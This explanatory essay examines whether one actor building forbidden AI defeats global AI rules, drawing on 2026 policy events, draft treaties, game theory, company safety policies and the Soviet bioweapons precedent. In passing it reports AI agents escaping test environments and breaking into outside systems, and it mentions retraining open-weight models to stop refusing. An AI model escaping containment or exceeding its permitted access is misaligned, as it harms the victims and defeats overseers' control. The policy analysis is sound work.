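# Whether one actor building an unconstrained AI defeats globally shared AI rules

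## What are globally shared AI rules, and what is the objection to them?

Globally shared AI rules are limits on building or using artificial intelligence that would bind all developers in all countries. No such limit is in force as of December 2026. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed several, from compulsory safety tests to a worldwide halt to training larger systems. A common objection is that rules restrain only the people who obey them, so one government, company or group could build the forbidden AI anyway, and everyone else would have held back for nothing.

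### The basic terms

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT consist of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers while processing text and other data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total measures the size of a training run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023.

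Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats usually used for training, though in practice developers get perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training run, and 25,000 would take a little over three weeks.

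After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. Anyone can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and run it or alter it, for instance by retraining it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, so an American official who speaks of a dialogue on superintelligence usually means a dialogue on AI. White House officials claimed in September that China's leader Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Loss of control means that an AI acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Verification means the methods parties to an agreement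 use to check that the others keep it.

### Safeguards, limits and values

People who call for global rules on AI may have different rules in mind. Some want required safeguards, under which a developer may build any system as long as it tests the system, lets outsiders examine it and can switch it off. Others want a limit on capability, so that nobody may build a system above a certain level. The two demands often appear together. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for an off-switch in every powerful system and for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support.

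Capability is hard to measure before a system exists, so drafters of limits tend to use training compute instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who knows the number of chips and the length of the training run can estimate it in advance. Compute is an imperfect proxy because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less of it, so a ceiling that looks strict one year may be loose a few years later. A FLOP threshold does not have to be a ceiling. The European Union's AI Act allows general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but presumes they pose systemic risk and places additional duties on their makers.

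Another kind of rule prescribes the values an AI must promote or respect, such as human rights, a religious code or the doctrine of a ruling party. China already has a domestic rule of this kind in its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Nobody has come close to agreeing on a global equivalent.

What counts as a violation depends on which kind of rule a treaty contains. A hobbyist can break a rule requiring safeguards by stripping the refusals out of a downloaded model, which takes a few chips and an afternoon. Breaking a limit on training size takes a large cluster and the money to run it. If the rule specifies which values a model must have, anyone who trains a model on different values violates it, even if the model is harmless. The objection that a single violator defeats the rules may therefore be nearly unanswerable for one kind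 of rule but weak for another.

The phrase "unconstrained AI" is also ambiguous. It can mean an AI that lacks the required safeguards, an AI that exceeds the permitted capability, or an AI that has escaped anyone's control. The hobbyist's model lacks safeguards, but it may be much weaker than the systems that other people can use against it. A superintelligence in a secret government laboratory exceeds the permitted capability even if its builders have added every safeguard they know of. Developers can also lose control of an AI without meaning to or setting out to break any rules, as three companies did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models; Anthropic and Meta later reported break-ins by their own models during tests, as The Straits Times'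 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts.

### What exists in December 2026

Most binding AI law is national or, in the EU's case, regional. The closest thing to a general treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable AI systems may be.

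The most prominent recent step in the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force. Six days earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. The American government has shown no wish to turn such warnings into international law. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

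Other governments have moved the opposite way, though so far only by issuing a statement. On 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint call for control of frontier AI, the most advanced models. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists twenty countries and the European Union as supporters, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission, and other sources give 22. The text is still open for endorsement, which may explain some of the difference. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign.

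The signatories want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest proposal, quoted in The Straits Times, is that UN members should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

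Almost all of this is about safeguards. enikos.gr's *AI*, which summarizes a Politico interview with the two leaders, points out that the signatories do not ask for a slowdown or a pause. In the interview, Stubb said he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, but that the form should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it sits within the UN. He hopes momentum will eventually draw in Washington and Beijing. The current text does not bind anyone, including the governments that signed it.

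At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he claimed a lead over China of at least a year, which he did not intend to open up, CBS News reported.

A channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents can be useful without being a rule. In the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche observes that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the two sides have even defined an "incident", which could be a stolen model, an intrusion or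 a market crash. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The November meetings bore him out, at least partly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA noted that neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*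 asks what human involvement would mean, since a commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm each strike. It also cites a precedent, the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that people, not machines, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, it is also unknown how either side would monitor the new understanding.

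Back in Washington, Trump went further and said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a departure for him, since he had long argued that regulation would help China. But he gave no date and did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would be applied, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observed. The next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place or what it settled.

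China says it prefers a wider arrangement. At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new bilateral channel reflected the narrow American approach, centred on safety warnings, more than China's support for broad multilateral rules. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China nevertheless did not join the September declaration. It has since agreed on a separate AI dialogue with Australia, one of the signatories, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

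### Two detailed proposals

Diplomats have produced little text, so the most precise versions of a global rule come from researchers. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to register it and submit to monitoring. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it includes clauses on enforcement. People could keep using today's AI applications.

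With a threshold of 16 chips, the drafters are trying to make the forbidden training run impractical on any single cluster small enough to avoid registration. At the 40 percent rate used above, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so someone who stayed just under the limit would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drafters concede that better algorithms could shrink this margin and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

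The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a less absolute proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree on a verified slowdown. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have without decisive action by the two governments. AI development continues in the meantime, and Kokotajlo wants the ideas behind it to be fully open to the public.

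One reader of the Plan A announcement took its makers to expect that the treaty will eventually fall apart, and to want a slowdown so that alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) can get ahead of work on capability. Another objected that restricting giant data centres would not stop a researcher from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to yield superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reply was that Plan A includes substantial measures against algorithmic progress, but no penalties for researchers who share what they know. The AI Futures Project also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which it calls a serious proposal that might even be better than its own recommendation. One participant described Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

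MIRI's draft and Plan A therefore differ in how long a treaty must last. Under MIRI's draft, the ban must hold until superintelligence is safe to build, however long that takes. Under Plan A, if its reader has interpreted it correctly, a treaty that broke after ten years would still be a success, provided that researchers had used the time well. A violation in the eleventh year would be a disaster for MIRI's plan but an expected event under Plan A.

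### The objection in steps

Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the Canadian parliament, put the objection to a witness in committee as a question. Suppose that Canada held back its own development and had treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stayed out. Would its adversaries not then be "proceeding with development in an AI arms race while we just watch"? The transcript is on openparliament.ca. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

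1. Someone will refuse the rules or secretly break them.
2. That someone will be able to build the AI that the rules forbid.
3. Nobody will stop them in time.
4. Their AI will harm or dominate everyone else.
5. Restraint therefore gains the others nothing.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its first premise, which is hard to deny because every law has people who break it. But premises 1 to 4 have to be true of the same actor, and it is easy to confuse a group that would certainly refuse with a government that could certainly build the AI. All four premises together can be unlikely even when the first is nearly certain. If a particular actor had a 95 percent chance of refusing, then a 40 percent chance of being able to build the AI, then even odds on each of the two remaining steps, the chance of all four would be under 10 percent. These figures are invented, and the total would be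 higher in a world with many such actors.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Even if all four premises are true, restraint might have allowed years of preparation or reduced the number of dangerous systems. It follows that restraint "gains nothing" only if the violator's AI does its full damage regardless of when it arrives and what the others did in the meantime.

Some who make the objection also believe that restraint leaves those who follow the rules worse off than if they had never agreed to them. Barrett went on to ask whether Canada could use AI models to defend itself against those of rogue states, and worried that a country which had held back might lack the tools. Bessent has made a similar case for the United States. He argued after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep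 their lead, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump applies the same logic to chip exports. If the United States refuses to sell to China, he said, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ. People who hold this stronger view see even an undemanding treaty as dangerous, while those who think restraint is merely useless see it as harmless.

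### Cheaters, outsiders and non-state violators

The "someone" in the first premise could be a cheater, an outsider or a non-state violator, and the argument's weak point depends on which one is meant.

Barrett had in mind outsiders, meaning states that never joined. An outsider has not agreed to the rules and has no duty to admit inspectors, so the first premise is true of it by definition. It also has less reason to hide, and other governments may know about its programme years before it succeeds. The argument then depends on whether those governments can and will act.

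A cheater is a party that breaks the rules in secret. It has to hide its project from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, which may not be possible, but it may also have far more resources than any outsider. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant said that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone outside the deal. He was replying to a proposal that the two countries station officials in each other's laboratories and keep new discoveries from the public. If those laboratories found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, he pointed out, both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other knowing.

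Non-state violators are companies, criminal groups or sects that act without a state's backing. For them, the second premise is the doubtful one, at least under a limit on training size, because few could assemble the compute. They also live on some state's territory, where the police can reach them if the state is willing. Rules on safeguards are much easier for them to break, since an open-weight model and a few chips may be enough.

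Who belongs in which group depends on who signs. If the United States and China both joined a treaty, the outsiders would mostly be countries with far less compute, and each of the two would worry mainly that the other was cheating. If the September declaration became a treaty with its current signatories, the two leading AI powers would be outsiders and could build what the treaty forbade without breaking it.

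## When is one violator enough to defeat a rule?

Once a violator has built the forbidden AI, how much everyone else's restraint still achieves depends on how their care combines with the violator's carelessness. Economists worked out the main possibilities decades before anyone drafted a treaty on AI.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

A public good is something that everyone in a community enjoys, whoever paid for it. Economists used to assume that the available amount is simply the total of what individuals contribute. Jack Hirshleifer argued in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that two other rules matter in practice. Write X for the amount available to everybody and x_i for the contribution of individual i, as Hirshleifer (1985) does in a correction to that article. The three rules are then:

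- Sum: X = x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_n
- Weakest link: X = min(x_1, x_2, ..., x_n)
- Best shot: X = max(x_1, x_2, ..., x_n)

Clean air roughly follows the sum rule, since each factory that filters its smoke improves the air a little. On a low island where every resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how high a tide the island can survive, so one resident's neglect can endanger everyone. Vaccine development is closer to the best-shot rule, because once one laboratory finds a good vaccine, everyone can use it, and the second-best vaccine adds little.

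Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride (leave others to contribute) least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which participants chose one after another, strongly confirmed this. A resident who neglects his stretch of wall floods his own house too, whereas someone who expects another laboratory to find the vaccine can just wait. This is mildly encouraging for AI rules, but it applies only to actors who believe that breaking the rules would hurt them too. A government convinced that its superintelligence would obey it has no such reason for care, and neither does a sect that welcomes a catastrophe.

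In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies the scheme to treaties. He distinguishes three kinds of goods. One state or a few can supply the first kind, such as deflecting an asteroid. The second kind depends on the states that contribute least. Eradicating smallpox was an example, because a single country with the disease could have reinfected the others. The third kind, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depends on the combined efforts of all states. Barrett discusses mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, in a separate chapter.

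Rules against building certain AI are a form of mutual restraint, and how much damage one defector can do varies from one such arrangement to another. Every country that stops testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere reduces the fallout, whatever the others do. But if a dozen laboratories agree to keep a dangerous virus sealed and one lets it out, the rest have achieved very little.

### Which AI harms depend on the least careful actor

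The clearest weakest-link case in AI is a superintelligence that escapes control and kills everyone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit, concedes that a single incautious project outside the treaty would "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states" if it reached extinction-level capabilities.

Publication can have a similar effect at much lower levels of capability. If one developer releases the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the novice can get that help even if every other model refuses. Likewise, once one researcher posts a method for training dangerous AI cheaply, other researchers can't prevent its use by keeping it secret.

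Most of the harm that AI does today, such as fraud, computer break-ins and bad medical advice, grows with the number of careless developers and users. If two of the three companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 had contained their agents, fewer organisations would have suffered intrusions, even if the third had not.

Safety research is partly a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to keep a powerful AI under control and publishes it, everyone can use it, including a violator who doesn't want to lose control of his own system. This is the argument for a treaty that only provides more time, as under Plan A, though the research has to finish before the violator finishes his system.

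Even the extinction case is a pure weakest-link problem only if each builder is almost certain to cause disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right that disaster is close to certain for any builder, one builder is enough and the number of others hardly matters. If the chance of disaster is instead 5 or 10 percent per builder, the number of builders matters because each one adds to the total risk.

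### Ten developers and one violator

In a hypothetical example, ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their accidents are independent. The chance that all ten avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.98^10, or about 81.7 percent, which leaves an 18.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Shared rules then reduce the annual risk from nine of the developers to 0.1 percent each, while the tenth ignores the rules.

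| Situation | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 2% | 18.3% |
| Rules; the violator carries on as before | 0.1% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Rules; the violator becomes far more dangerous | 0.1% | 15% | 15.8% |
| Rules; break-even point | 0.1% | 17.6% | 18.3% |

If the violator poses the same risk as before, the rules remove more than four fifths of the total danger. If its own risk rises to 15 percent, they remove only about a seventh. The violator would have to become almost nine times as dangerous as before for the rules to remove none of the danger.

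A yearly risk of 2.9 percent is still unsafe, because it adds up to about 25 percent over ten years, compared with 87 percent with no rules. One can therefore accept that partial rules achieve a great deal and still want every country to join. MIRI's researchers, for example, think a treaty can work without complete adoption, but that a pause cannot fully remove the risk until it covers the whole world.

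Several mechanisms listed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team could push a violator from 2 percent to 15. The most careful actors slow down while reckless ones continue, which leaves a more reckless actor with the leading system. Researchers may move to countries outside the treaty, and since few people can advance the most capable AI, even a handful could make a difference there. Companies that skip safety work can undercut those that pay for it, which may then lobby their governments against joining. Governments inside the treaty might also run secret research at unmonitored sites. MIRI's team adds that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the country in second place would catch up and continue.

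Restraint can also make a violator less dangerous. A developer that relies on copying the leaders has less to copy when they stop publishing or stop advancing. If the countries inside the treaty make the chips, they can refuse to sell them to the violator. For this reason, MIRI's researchers conclude that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" as long as the coalition controls the chip supply. The example doesn't settle which effect is larger, but it shows that a defender of the objection has to establish that other people's restraint makes the violator much more dangerous than it would otherwise be.

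### The unilateralist's curse

A developer who breaks a shared rule may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do good. In one example, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, making it public despite their objections.

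In such a group the most optimistic member decides for all. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one member is badly mistaken. If each of n actors has a probability p of going ahead when it should not, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each capable actor has a 1 percent chance per year of a wrongful launch (p = 1 percent), the chance of at least one wrongful launch in a given year is 4.9 percent with five actors and 63.4 percent with a hundred. Even with five, the chance over ten years is close to 40 percent.

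Rules can reduce either the number of capable actors or each actor's likelihood of going ahead. With a hundred actors, halving that likelihood lowers the yearly chance that at least one goes ahead from 63.4 to 39.4 percent. Cutting the number of actors to five instead lowers it to 4.9 percent. To get the same result, persuasion alone would have to make each of the hundred actors twenty times less likely to go ahead. This is an argument for controlling what people need to build dangerous AI, especially chips, rather than relying on their promises. It also makes the number of capable actors one of the most important facts in the dispute.

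The formula overstates the danger if actors tend to make the same mistakes. AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a hundred of them do not make a hundred independent judgements. If they all shared exactly the same opinion, a hundred actors would be no more dangerous than one. Actors can also learn from each other's refusals. A laboratory that notices that every competent rival has declined to run an experiment ought to consider whether they know something it doesn't.

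Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that in such situations each member should give some weight to what the group would decide, for instance by talking it over or accepting a vote, even when convinced of their own view. Shared AI rules would turn that advice into an obligation. But the same reasoning counts against giving any one member a veto over harmless projects, because then the most pessimistic member would decide for everyone.

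### A race in which safety costs speed

The curse concerns actors who ignore each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that watch and respond to each other. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

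A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead and on the enmity between the teams. If the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − d to overtake, and winning at that level is worth about s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking pays when s − d is larger than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is larger than d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is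 70 percent. With half the enmity, it can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

On this reasoning, a violator undermines other people's caution mainly when it is close behind them and they fear it winning. If it is far behind, they can be as careful as they like. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that teams take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for proposals for a transparent race. It may not apply to Plan A, which combines openness with a verified slowdown, because the model doesn't include treaties, inspectors or penalties.

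Several of the model's other assumptions are debatable. It assumes that one winner takes everything, that teams cannot revise their initial safety levels, and that a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. It also assumes that safety precautions only slow a team down. Some evidence supports this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced monitoring that takes about 20 percent extra compute after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But carelessness can also slow a team down. OpenAI later stopped training its most capable models to work on safety and security, so a laboratory that skips precautions may not stay ahead for long.

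### Is copying the violator the best reply?

Much of the objection's practical force comes from the further argument that if a rival is going to build the forbidden AI anyway, we had better build it too. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how a country ranks four possible outcomes. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for that country and 1 the worst.

| Outcome for the country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Racing only adds danger |
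|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a single round with no authority over the players, this is "fatal to the collective good", as Scott Barrett (1999) puts it. Repetition helps because each side can punish a breach in a later round, and a treaty can change the payoffs by penalizing breaches. Governments would play a game about testing requirements many times, but they might play the game about who first builds a superintelligence only once.

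In the story behind the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a country prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own AI, but it still wants to race if it expects its rival to. If we treat the numbers in the table as measuring how good each outcome is, the country should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. It needs assurance more than threats, and good verification may be enough to sustain the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification can reveal a breach, but someone then has to make the breach unprofitable.

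The last column describes a country that should hold back even after its rival has started racing, because a second racer would only add another chance of disaster. The objection depends on this case not arising.

Which column is correct depends on the danger. If the danger is a rival government that fully controls a powerful AI and uses it for conquest or coercion, having a comparable AI may well protect a country. Bessent reasons this way when he argues that American laboratories should keep their lead. If the danger is loss of control, a second project protects against the first one's escaped AI only if it produces a defence in time, and its own AI may also escape.

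Many people fear both a catastrophic loss of control and domination by a rival, so they have to weigh one against the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violator racing alone has a 10 percent chance of catastrophically losing control, and that a second racer would add an equal and independent chance, for 19 percent in total. Suppose also that, if no one loses control, the violator is certain to dominate the other country when racing alone but has only a 50 percent chance when that country races too. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of D, the country's expected loss is 10 + 0.9D if it stays out and 19 + 0.405D if it races. Racing is better only if domination is more than about 18 percent as bad as the catastrophe. If competition makes both sides cut corners until each has a 20 percent chance of losing control, that threshold rises to about 45 percent.

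People who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about whether to race a violator, because someone who thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction will race at almost any odds. A country can also respond to a violator without racing, for example by strengthening its defences or cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

### Two companies that loosened their own rules

AI companies have already weakened their promises because they feared a less careful rival. These promises were voluntary rather than required by a treaty, but the reasoning is the same as in the objection.

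Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that general commitment. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it relaxed its rule.

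In the post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons besides competition from rivals. It says that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Longer laboratory trials did not clearly show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic had also hoped that such thresholds would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. It doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". On competition, one of the company's executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

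The new policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures at least match theirs. Anthropic makes no such promise for the case the objection describes, in which a close rival has weak protections. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a developer in that model gives up some of its lead to improve safety.

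Some of Anthropic's duties apply whatever its rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and will publish regular risk reports. If it justifies going ahead largely because others already pose similar risks, it must set out the comparison and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

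OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) contains a narrower provision, which allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The provision covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI sees a risk of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

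OpenAI reasons that the rival's system would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve less. This argument is sound for weakest-link harms. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second model's refusals protect few people. The argument is much weaker for harms that accumulate, such as cyberattacks, because a second poorly guarded system gives attackers more capacity even if they can still use the first. The condition on overall risk should in principle separate the two cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

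Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that make the clause less permissive than it seems on its own, but imitation remains a problem. If several companies each promise only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful one, a single violator can lead them all to lower their safety standards to slightly above its own.

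The two policies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must confirm that a careless rival exists before it may loosen its safeguards. Anthropic must have good evidence that no careless rival is near before it is required to delay. Since companies know little about each other's unreleased models, Anthropic will seldom have that evidence, and its promise to delay may seldom apply. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a promise it could not keep alone would also have been worth little.

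OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both held back at times without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Competition therefore does not rule out every unilateral pause, but a short pause sets a company back less than an indefinite one, and neither company has offered to stop for good while others continue.

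OpenAI describes its difficulty as one of assurance, saying that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards that require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, so that the more cautious ones do not fall behind. A player in a stag hunt would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same in the hope that others would stop first. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick alongside other tests, and it has published its own results over time. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their figures, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's, because they come from the company's internal code.

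## What happened when someone broke earlier treaties and bans?

Treaties and laws are harder to abandon than a company's voluntary promises, but states and individuals have broken them too. In several cases, inspectors, scientists and historians have worked out who broke the rule, how long the violation stayed hidden and what happened to the rule afterward.

### Biological weapons: cheating where nobody could inspect

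The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Zilinskas (2016) concludes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's most important provisions when it signed. After signing, it expanded its weapons programme and used the new technique of genetic engineering to make pathogens deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian agency, ran much of the work. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*.

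Western governments suspected a violation, especially after anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979 and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. But the programme's first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach the West until 1989, 17 years after the signing. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia promised American and British officials access to its facilities. Its military biological institutes have stayed closed to outsiders, Zilinskas writes, and since Vladimir Putin came to power Russia has claimed that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

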